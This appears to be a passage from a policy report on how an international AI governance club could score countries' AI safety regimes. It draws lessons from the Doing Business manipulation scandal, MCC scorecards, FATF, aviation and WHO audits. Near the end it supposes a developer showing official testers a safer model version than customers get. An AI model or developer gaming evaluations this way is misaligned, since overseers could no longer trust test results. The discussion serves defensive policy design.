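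One of the three concerned a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about its effect, so the managers could defend giving it more credit. Many scores for AI safety rules would be open to similar arguments, because an assessor has to decide whether a duty is "clear" or "partial". Pressure to change a score is easier to resist when the raw value is a figure in dollars per tonne.

In the draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan led the list of countries that had improved most, with Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who by then oversaw it, wanted Jordan out of first place. When a check found Jordan's data correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms because he suspected that its government had influenced the local experts, although an internal check had confirmed most of the country's data.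 He defended this decision to the investigators. An assessor needs some power to reject suspicious evidence, but here there were no written rules for using it.

The investigators found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva rejected the findings about her, saying "I disagree fundamentally", according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*. Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators didn't find his denial credible. Machen and colleagues say their findings don't imply misconduct by Chinese or other government officials, who had a legitimate interest in their ranks. A scorer can change a result to please a government even if the government only complains.

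The corrected figures put China 85th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia was no longer the most improved economy. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that Azerbaijan returned to the ten most improved. The changes to the United Arab Emirates' data hadn't affected its rank.

The Bank also sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their business rules. Saudi Arabia bought a lot of it, and after the 2018 edition the Bank worked with China on a series of projects to raise China's results. Alfaro and colleagues, the outside panel that reviewed the index, said the Bank shouldn't score countries while taking payment to coach them.

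### What went wrong, and what the successor changed

| Behaviour | What changes | Example from *Doing Business* | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform to the test | Laws and procedures, mainly those the index covers | India's 46 proposals | Surveys of firms, and checks on things outside the index |
| Pressure on the scorer | The assessor's judgement | China's result in the 2018 edition | Independent assessors and written reasons for late changes |
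| False data | The evidence given to the assessor | Officials telling local experts how to answer | Anonymous experts, published data and spot checks |

Reforms aimed at what an index measures at least change something in the country, and the change may be useful. Pressure and false data can raise a score without any change in the rules. The two can occur together, as when pressure from above led *Doing Business* staff to enter data they knew were wrong.

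There is less evidence about false data from governments. Bank staff told the panel they believed officials in several countries had instructed experts how to answer, but nobody has documented these cases publicly. An AI club might have more trouble with this than the Bank did. To find out how long it takes to register a company, an assessor can ask several of the thousands of lawyers and accountants who know, but perhaps 20 people know how thoroughly a regulator examined a frontier model, and most of them work for the regulator or the developer.

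The World Bank (2021) closed *Doing Business* on September 16, 2021, and promised a new approach. By November it was planning to unveil a replacement in about two years, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021). Alfaro and colleagues had recommended recruiting more contributors, selecting them at random from a qualified pool, guaranteeing their anonymity, publishing every anonymous answer, ending paid coaching, and setting up a permanent outside review board. Machen and colleagues had recommended regular independent audits and keeping the rankings within the team until they were final.

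The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), appeared in October 2024 with 50 economies. It gives separate scores for written regulations, public services, and how easily firms can follow the rules and use those services in practice. It has no overall ranking. Its data come from surveys of firms as well as experts, and the Bank publishes the detailed data so others can recalculate the results.

A club could copy most of this. But the Bank reduced the pressure on its staff partly by removing the number that governments cared about most, and a club couldn't do the same because it has to accept or reject each applicant. Governments would know exactly which decision to try to influence. The staff who scored applications would also work for the club's members, some of which would want an ally admitted or a competitor kept out. The club could ask an outside body to do the scoring and publish its reasons,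 but the members would still choose that body and pay for it.

### How much of the reform was real

In 2002, 13 percent of countries required fewer than six procedures to start a business, and by 2014 half did. Some of that would have happened without a ranking, because many governments were cutting regulation anyway.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether progress sped up after the Bank introduced its full ranking in 2006. Beyond the existing trend, the number of procedures fell by about 2 percent and the cost of starting a business by about 5 percent. Both effects are small and only weakly significant, but they may be underestimates because the Bank had introduced its ratings gradually and governments had begun to react before 2006. Waiting times and minimum capital requirements did not clearly depart from their trends.

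Those figures describe official rules, and when official times fell, firms' actual waits were as likely to rise as to fall. Evidence that the reforms helped the economy is also limited. Among the research the Bank cited in support of its indicators, Alfaro and colleagues found only one paper that tested whether changes in an indicator led to better outcomes. They also cite two Bank economists who reviewed a decade of reforms meant to help very small businesses register and found that most produced a modest increase in registered firms at best.

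Still, some of the reforms were plainly improvements. A founder who can register a company in one day instead of 27 benefits, even if the government made the change for the ranking. A ranking can also give a minister who already wants reform an outside standard to use against officials who profit from red tape. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, acknowledges the "powerful motivational effect" of rankings but advises against using global indicators of this kind as explicit goals for reform projects. The Bank had been doing so on a large scale. A draft of the evaluation linked the index to 681 projects and $15.5 billion in lending.

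Reforms made to raise an index score could be a useful start for AI safety, because a regulator can't demand a safety case without a law that lets it. In the model, a country whose written rules get full marks has at least created the powers that later enforcement would need. Whether anyone uses those powers depends on what the government gains by going beyond written rules.

The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for cases where a government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere, such as an anti-corruption commission, but the copy doesn't do the job. The analogy is with harmless snakes that have evolved to look like venomous ones. Donors and other outsiders reward the form because they can see it, so the government has little reason to build the ability to do the job.

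Mimicry can be sincere, since a ministry may believe that it has regulated AI once it has a statute based on the EU's, a safety institute and a seat at international summits. If the institute has no access to models, few engineers and no influence over releases, it does little for safety. It may still earn the country points for practice, because many indices count an institution or a budget as implementation. The 33 points for practice in the model would then require much less than 200 units, and the country could still pass if the pass mark were raised above what written rules alone can earn.

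An assessor can look for mimicry by asking for evidence that an institute couldn't produce just by existing, such as a change that a developer made because of the institute's tests. But a young institute may not have such evidence yet, and it may become effective if the people it hires take the work seriously.

### AI rankings as publicity and as targets

Governments already advertise their AI ranks. Egypt rose from 65th to 51st in the 2025 Oxford Insights readiness index, and its technology minister credited the country's efforts to use AI to serve society, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Egypt's overall score rose by less than two points, to 57.5, in a year when the index's makers also changed their method. On policy capacity it scored 100 out of 100, level with the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia. We would expect this gap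 between policy capacity and overall score if policies are easier to produce than infrastructure or skills. Any government that wrote a decent strategy before it could afford data centres would have similar scores, so the gap is no sign of gaming.

China's state-owned press uses rankings in much the same way. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) reported that China ranked second of 40 countries in a new AI governance index and was the only major developing country near the top. China's central government and the Shanghai government both back the centre that produced the index.

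Some governments have also set themselves targets. Vietnam's 2021 national strategy sets a goal of ranking among the world's top 50 countries in AI research, development and application by 2030. If Vietnam used the Oxford Insights index to judge its progress, it would have met the target in January 2026 because Oxford Insights corrected its own mistakes.

These responses are mild compared with those to *Doing Business*. Publicity doesn't change a score, and nobody appears to have documented a government pressing the makers of an AI index or giving them false data. But no AI index is yet used to decide anything as valuable as access to chips, so governments' good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how they would behave in a club that used one this way.

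AI indices may also have prompted some real policy. The East-West Management Institute, a partner in GIRAI, says the index's first edition informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia (EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*). This is a partner's own account and gives no details of what changed, but it's plausible, because a ministry with three people working on AI can save a lot of time by reading a list of what other countries have done.

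### The index makers' interests

Index makers want attention, and a ranking gets more of it than a table of laws. Doshi and colleagues counted more mentions of *Doing Business* in online media between 2010 and 2017 than of seven rival indices combined. When reviewers recommended dropping the ranking in 2013, the World Bank's managers refused, partly because it generated interest. Index makers may also depend on governments for documents, funding or paid work. Oxford Insights both ranks governments and advises them on AI, which raises the same question as the Bank's paid coaching, although there is no sign that the advisory work has affected a score.

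An index maker's nationality or source of funding is weak evidence of bias by itself. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, disclose funding from Chinese state research programmes, and their index shows China overtaking the United States to come first. They give a reason that anyone can check: the United States had repealed its 2023 executive order on AI safety. The same team's GIAIS, published a few months earlier, had put the United States first and mistakenly left out China's rules on generative AI, which is unlikely to have helped China. The Chinese government-backed centre in the *China Daily* report also ranked the United States first. Canada's government funds the development agency that supports GIRAI, but GIRAI gave Canada a lower score than Brazil or Chile.

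The nationality of an index's makers is less informative than whether its errors tend to favour their country or clients, and whether outsiders get the same scores from the same evidence. The makers' ideas about good governance probably matter more than their nationality too. The AGILE Index rests on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", which would poorly suit a group that wanted strict rules everywhere. GIRAI starts from human rights. Neither choice is dishonest, but each favours some countries before anyone collects data.

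If a club accepted several indices, applicants would submit their highest score. Suppose a country deserves 55, the pass mark is 60, and each index has a typical random error of 5 points. The country has about a 16 percent chance of passing on any one index. If it can choose the best of three scores with independent errors, its chance rises to about 40 percent. Requiring a pass on all three would reduce the first country's chance to less than half a percent, but a country that deserved 65 would then fail about 40 percent of the time.

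Rival indices may also share errors. The World Economic Forum, the Heritage Foundation and the Fraser Institute each used *Doing Business* data in an index of their own, according to the Independent Evaluation Group. A manipulated answer could therefore raise a country's standing in several indices, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Other indices already use GIRAI's data, according to EWMI.

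A club of countries could stop members from picking whichever index favours them by naming one index in its founding agreement. Norway would then have a strong reason to argue for GIRAI, and China for GIAIS or AGILE. Each could defend its choice with a respectable view of what good AI governance means, without falsifying any answers.

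## Scores and assessments that already decide access

Governments and international bodies already grade foreign regimes to decide who gets development grants, easy access to banking, new air routes and vaccine orders. These schemes don't cover AI, but the people who run them have for years faced the club's problem of judging a foreign government's rules when that government has a lot to gain from passing.

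### Development grants

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US agency founded in 2004, gives poorer countries large grants called compacts. Every year it scores more than 100 countries on 22 indicators of how justly they govern, how free their economies are, and how much they invest in their people. Most of the data come from outside organizations.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out how countries pass. On most indicators, a country must score above the median for its income group. Overall, it must pass at least 11 of the 22 indicators, including personal freedom and either control of corruption or government accountability. The agency's board then chooses among the countries and may weigh other information. A country that fails normally gets no compact, and past compacts have been worth $66 million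 to $698 million.

A scorecard that counts passes ignores how far a country falls short on the indicators it fails. allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reports that Liberia passed 12 indicators despite results of 9 percent for employment opportunity and 25 percent for girls' completion of primary school. A country that missed 12 indicators would have failed the scorecard, even if it missed each one narrowly.

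The median rule also means that about half the countries in each income group fail an indicator, even if they all improve. In 2013, Benin's corruption score was exactly the median and Sierra Leone's was just below it, so both failed. The Center for Global Development called them "in effect the best 'failers'". According to Igoe (2013), both had passed the year before, and the agency found no evidence that either had become more corrupt. The board still stopped work on both countries' compacts.

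Dunning, Karver and Kenny (2014), in *Hating on the Hurdle*, counted 85 cases between 2004 and 2014 in which a country met every requirement except the one on corruption. They also looked at 12 low-income countries near the median in 2013, six that passed and six that failed. Each country's margin of error included the pass mark and the scores of the other 11.

Some errors don't show up in the margin of error. In 2000, leaked tapes showed Peru's intelligence chief bribing judges, legislators and television executives. Dunning and colleagues note that Peru's corruption score fell sharply only after the tapes came out. Until then, experts had rated the country less corrupt than Mexico or Bulgaria. An AI regulator that approved everything in private could similarly keep a good reputation.

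It is unclear how much the scorecard encourages reform. The MCC Office of Inspector General's *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2014) cites a survey of more than 600 policymakers and practitioners, who named the agency's criteria among the three most influential outside assessments. But the study's own analysis found no convincing statistical effect. Countries just below a pass mark, which should have the most reason to improve, reformed no faster than countries just above it. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, give or take 0.2, so a modest effect is still possible. *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2010) found a strong early response on corruption, which seemed to weaken as countries became less certain about the timing and amount of aid.

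Some governments organize around the score. Niger set up a committee to work on its policies and the quality of its data, and Liberia's finance ministry has an "MCC Eligibility Office", according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). Neither is evidence of gaming. Using outside data protects the agency's staff from pressure to change a score, but whoever produces the data can come under pressure instead. The scorecard used *Doing Business* figures until the World Bank discontinued that index.

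The Millennium Challenge Corporation survived the Trump administration's 2025 review of foreign aid, but in a smaller form. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $609 million, down from $930 million in 2025, and describes adding an "America First lens" to country selection.

The agency also changed its pass rule in November 2025. Countries previously had to pass control of corruption, but they can pass government accountability instead. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Millennium Challenge Corporation’s New Country Scorecards Discriminate Against Development Impact*, nine countries, including Ecuador, now pass the scorecard but would have failed under the old corruption rule. In December 2025, the board chose Ecuador as its only new compact country. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries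 for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites Ecuador's "strong performance on the MCC scorecard" and the wish to strengthen American partnerships in the region.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. With nine regional bodies, it evaluates about 200 jurisdictions and gives each one two sets of ratings.

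One set of ratings covers technical compliance, or whether a country's laws and institutions meet FATF's 40 recommendations. Assessors rate the country on each recommendation, from compliant, meaning no shortcomings, to non-compliant, meaning major ones (FinIntegrity). The other set covers effectiveness, or whether the system works. Here they rate 11 outcomes, such as how well officials supervise banks and whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

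Assessors visit the country and draft a report. The country's government can comment on the draft and meet the assessors to argue its case. The assessors alone decide which ratings to propose, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. A plenary of member governments then discusses the report.

The two sets of ratings diverge enormously. FATF (2022) reported on 120 evaluated jurisdictions:

| | Laws satisfactory | Effective in practice |
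|---|---|---|
| All 40 recommendations | 76% | No single figure |
| Revealing who really owns companies | 52% | 9% |
| Supervising banks and other firms | No single figure | 10% |
| Preventive measures by private firms | No single figure | 3% |

Even if every country that was effective on company ownership also had adequate laws, only about one in six countries with adequate laws was effective, so a club that judged effectiveness by statutes alone would have been wrong about the rest.

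The figure for laws had risen from 36 percent in 2012, so the evaluations probably encouraged governments to legislate. But FATF complains that many take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws and don't focus on results. Some of the gap is also due to delay, because a new law needs staff and court cases before it can have an effect.

Poor ratings can put a country on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country could enter the review that leads to listing if it got the lowest effectiveness rating on six of the 11 outcomes, regardless of its laws, or if it got poor marks on 20 of the 40 recommendations. Banks tend to treat listed countries as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

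Promises and new laws aren't enough to get a country off the FATF grey list. Monaco got a preliminary pass in June 2026 but still had to undergo an on-site assessment (Tanti (2026), *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). It left the list in October with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

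A much shorter black list calls for stronger measures. By then it contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Ukraine had repeatedly asked FATF to add Russia, whose membership FATF suspended in 2023. Governments judge one another in this system, so it can't exclude diplomacy entirely.

The accuracy of the effectiveness ratings is hard to check because nobody knows how much money criminals launder in each country. A new round of evaluations has started on a six-year cycle, and countries have three years to fix their main deficiencies, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF’s fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*.

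### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits its member states on eight elements of aviation safety oversight, including legislation, qualified inspectors and surveillance of airlines. A country's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO doesn't bar low scorers from anything, but it publicly flags countries with an unresolved "significant safety concern", and other governments can act on that.

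The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends a team to a country's aviation regulator and puts the country in Category 1 if the regulator meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), or Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights as their own. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, and during that time American airlines could still expand there.

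Thailand got very different results from ICAO and the FAA. ICAO flagged it in June 2015 and lifted the flag in October 2017. The FAA downgraded it in December 2015 and didn't restore Category 1 until April 2025. Both used the same international standards, but ICAO's flag concerned one serious problem, the way Thailand certified its airlines, while the FAA looked at Thailand's safety oversight more generally. A club that accepted the absence of a flag as proof of good oversight would have admitted Thailand more than seven years before the FAA restored its rating.

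Crashes are too rare for researchers to check one country's audit score against its accidents. A badly supervised country with one fatal crash per million flights and 100,000 flights a year still has a 37 percent chance of having no fatal crash in ten years. Researchers can pool many countries, but then wealth confounds the comparison, as it did with pandemic deaths, because rich countries also have newer aircraft and better airports.

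A plane crash, like harm from AI, can be hard to count against any one country's regulator. The FAA had restored Indonesia to Category 1 two years before a Boeing 737 MAX crashed there in 2018, killing 189 people. Investigators found faults in Indonesia and a dangerous flaw in the aircraft's flight-control system, which the FAA itself had certified.

Gaming seems less of a problem when an inspector can ask to see a pilot's licence file or accompany an official on an airline inspection. But many audit questions concern whether a procedure or manual exists, and a government can hire consultants to write those.

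### Medicines

The World Health Organization (WHO) assigns medicines regulators a maturity level from 1 to 4. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system, and Level 4 means an advanced one that keeps improving. WHO's benchmarking tool has more than 250 sub-indicators, grouped into functions such as approving products, inspecting factories and monitoring side effects. The regulator assesses itself first, then a WHO-led team visits. The regulator's weakest function sets its overall level, so an excellent laboratory can't make up for poor factory inspections.

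Level 3 is valuable to countries that make vaccines. UN agencies generally buy only WHO-approved vaccines, and WHO considers a vaccine for approval only if the producing country's regulator is good enough.

In 2022 WHO added a further review for regulators whose decisions other countries might want to rely on. A regulator at Level 3 or above can apply to become a "WHO-listed authority", but reviewers first examine how it performs. They can, for example, watch its inspectors at work in a factory and read its assessments of actual products. Listing covers only the functions and kinds of product reviewed. Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland were the first to qualify, in October 2023, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom followed in August 2025.

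The new list replaces an older group of "stringent regulatory authorities", which WHO had defined largely by whether they belonged, as of October 2015, to an international body that harmonizes drug standards. South Korea and Singapore joined that body too late to count. An AI club could make the same mistake if it automatically counted countries friendly to its founders as strict.

There is little evidence on whether maturity levels predict safer medicines. India's regulator passed WHO's benchmarking for vaccines in 2017. Five years later, WHO issued an alert about contaminated Indian cough syrups after more than 60 children died in the Gambia. The benchmarking hadn't covered syrups, so it may still have been right about vaccines. An AI regulator might similarly be good at reviewing chatbots but know very little about models that design proteins.

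### What an AI club could copy

| Assessor | Evidence | Standard | Pass rule | Chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge Corporation | Desk review of outside data | Mostly relative to income group | Half the indicators plus required ones, then the board's choice | Public comment on the method |
| FATF | Documents and a visit | Fixed | Separate ratings for laws and results | Comments on the draft, a meeting, plenary discussion |
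| ICAO | Audits and document checks | Fixed | One percentage, with flags for serious problems | Comments on findings and a plan to fix them |
| FAA | Visit to the regulator | Fixed, based on ICAO's | Pass or fail | Talks before a downgrade, and later reassessment |
| WHO | Self-assessment, a visit, and observed work before listing | Fixed | Weakest function sets the level | A plan to fix gaps, and reassessment |

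Rating practice separately from law is probably the most useful feature for a club to copy. If FATF had averaged its ratings of laws and results, progress on legislation would have hidden much of the failure to supervise anyone. WHO's rule of rating a regulator by its weakest function has a similar advantage, but it makes good regulators more likely to fail because of measurement error.

Visits make an assessment harder to game because assessors can follow up on a suspicious answer. Visits would be easier to do well in AI than in finance. A country may have thousands of banks, lawyers and estate agents, so FATF's assessors can look at only a sample. If a country has three or four frontier developers, a visiting team could read the regulator's file on every major model.

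The standards are much harder to copy. ICAO's standards date back to a treaty signed in 1944. FATF published its first recommendations in 1990 but didn't rate effectiveness separately until the round that began in 2013. The FAA can tell Thailand that it falls short of rules Thailand accepted when it joined ICAO. AI has no equivalent set of accepted rules, so a country that failed an assessment could reasonably say it never agreed to the standards.

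Without agreed standards, a visiting team could still check whether a regulator read a developer's safety report, asked questions and followed its own procedures. It would have more trouble judging whether the regulator was right to approve the model, because nobody has settled how much testing is enough before the release of a model that might help someone make a pathogen. An aviation inspector, by contrast, knows how often a pilot must be retested.

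### Deciding, screening and re-examining

How much harm an error in an AI score does depends on how a club uses the score. If the score alone decides entry, its errors directly affect which countries get in. None of the schemes above gives a desk-based score that much power. The MCC comes closest, but its board can reject countries that pass and has occasionally chosen one that failed, such as Georgia.

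If the club uses the score for screening, it rejects low-scoring countries without a full review and reviews the high-scoring ones before deciding. Suppose again that 40 countries apply, 10 with strict regimes and 30 with lax ones. A lenient screen might let through 98 percent of the strict countries and 40 percent of the lax ones, leaving about 22 for a panel to review. If the panel judges 95 percent of each group correctly, the club admits about 9 strict countries and, on average, 0.6 lax ones. If the club decided by the score alone, with 90 percent accuracy, it would admit 3 lax ones.

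The calculation assumes that the score and the panel make independent errors. A government that passed the screen because of an impressive statute and a new institute may impress the panel for the same reasons. The club would do better if the panel concentrated on things the score doesn't measure, such as how the regulator handled a particular model.

Screening also saves less effort in AI than in other fields. FATF has around 200 jurisdictions to cover. If only a dozen countries with frontier developers or large data centres applied to an AI club, the club could review all of them without screening them first.

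The third use is to prompt a new review of existing members. In March 2024, FATF raised the US rating on company ownership to largely compliant because a new law required companies to tell the government who owned them. A year later, the US Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement. A member of an AI club could likewise repeal a duty or dismiss half of its regulator's engineers soon after joining. A regularly updated index could show the change long before the next scheduled visit.

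False alarms would do relatively little harm here, because they lead to a visit rather than an expulsion. Suppose the club has 20 members and one seriously weakens its regime during the year. If the index flags 80 percent of such cases and 10 percent of unchanged members, the club makes about three extra visits a year instead of 20. It would still need routine visits for the cases the index misses, such as a regulator that keeps its staff but tells them to stop asking difficult questions.

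The American agency already has such a rule, which lets it suspend or end a programme if a partner country shows a "significant policy reversal". A club would want its own rule in the founding agreement, since members might be reluctant to create one later against a country whose market they need.

### Published rules against case-by-case judgment

Scoring countries takes less work than having a committee consider each applicant on its merits. The MCC can score over 100 countries every year from a desk, while FATF and its regional bodies took from 2013 to the end of 2021 to produce 120 evaluations. With published rules, a government also knows what it has to do, and members find it harder to let in a friend or shut out a rival unnoticed.

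Those rules may also affect the incentive. Devex's *Does the MCC effect exist?* describes survey evidence that countries respond less to the MCC's criteria when their policymakers think politics decides who gets selected. If applicants to an AI club believed admission depended on relations with Washington or Brussels, they would have a reason to spend money on lobbyists instead of inspectors.

A score can leave most of the choice open. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* notes that the vast majority of countries chosen for compacts had passed. This limits favouritism. But the pass rates for each income group imply that roughly 45 countries passed in 2025, and the board chose one of them for a new compact. Limited money and existing programmes explain some of that, though the board still had much more influence on the outcome than the score did.

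The people who write the rules have discretion too. Once the agency stopped requiring a pass on corruption, Ecuador could qualify without an exception. There were decent reasons for the change, since Dunning and colleagues had years earlier recommended dropping the requirement because the data were too imprecise. But an AI club that wanted to admit an ally with weak enforcement could use the same method, calling its enforcement indicator unreliable and dropping the requirement when the ally needed it. The club could make this harder by announcing changes at least a year ahead and applying them only to later applications.

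Case-by-case judgment works better when a regime is unusual or the data are bad. A panel could have noticed that nothing had changed in Benin. But panels can also be captured, and their capture is harder to prove. Assessors may go easy on a country whose experts will assess their own country next, or they may hope to work for the developers they are assessing. The FAA belongs to a government whose airlines can gain when a foreign regulator fails its assessment. Nothing suggests that this explains the Mexican downgrade, but members of an AI club would have a similar conflict of interest whenever an applicant's companies competed with theirs.

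A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria and let a panel depart from them if it gives its reasons in writing. A determined majority could still favour an ally, but the next rejected applicant could quote those reasons.

### Making a score harder to game

A government that knows when assessors are coming can prepare for them. Inspectors often visit restaurant kitchens and factories unannounced, and in May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign drug plants. It is harder to surprise a foreign government, which controls the visas and the building. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand an inspection of another at very short notice, but no member has used that right in almost three decades.

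An AI club could get much of the same benefit by choosing files without warning. Suppose a regulator says it examined 20 models last year, but five of the 20 files are fake. If the club's assessors pick four at random and ask for them within two days, they have a 72 percent chance of getting at least one fake. If they pick eight, the chance is 95 percent. They would still have to recognize the fake, perhaps by asking the developer for its copy of the correspondence.

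The club could also rotate its indicators. If a score always uses the same 20 questions, a government can prepare for those and ignore everything else. The club could instead publish 100 questions and draw 20 at random for each round. Applicants would still know all the rules in advance, but a government that had dealt with only 60 of the 100 questions could expect to score about 60 percent.

The drawback is that, with 20 questions drawn from 100, that government's score would typically vary by about 10 points between draws by chance. Rotation would also make a country's results hard to compare over time. The club could keep a fixed set of essential requirements, such as a binding duty to test models, and use the rotating questions to decide what inspectors look at closely.

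Testing the models themselves comes closest to measuring what the club cares about, because a statute can't make a dangerous model refuse a dangerous request. But companies can game tests too. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they ran. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on the road. A developer could similarly give official testers a version of its model with stronger safeguards than customers get, so the testers should buy access anonymously. That wouldn't work for models that a company uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones.

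Tests of a model mainly assess its developer. To assess the regulator, the club could compare the faults its own testers find with those in the regulator's files. If the testers find ten serious faults, and the regulator already knew about eight and had demanded fixes, the regulator is probably doing its job. If it knew about only one, the club would have little reason to rely on the government's score for safety law.
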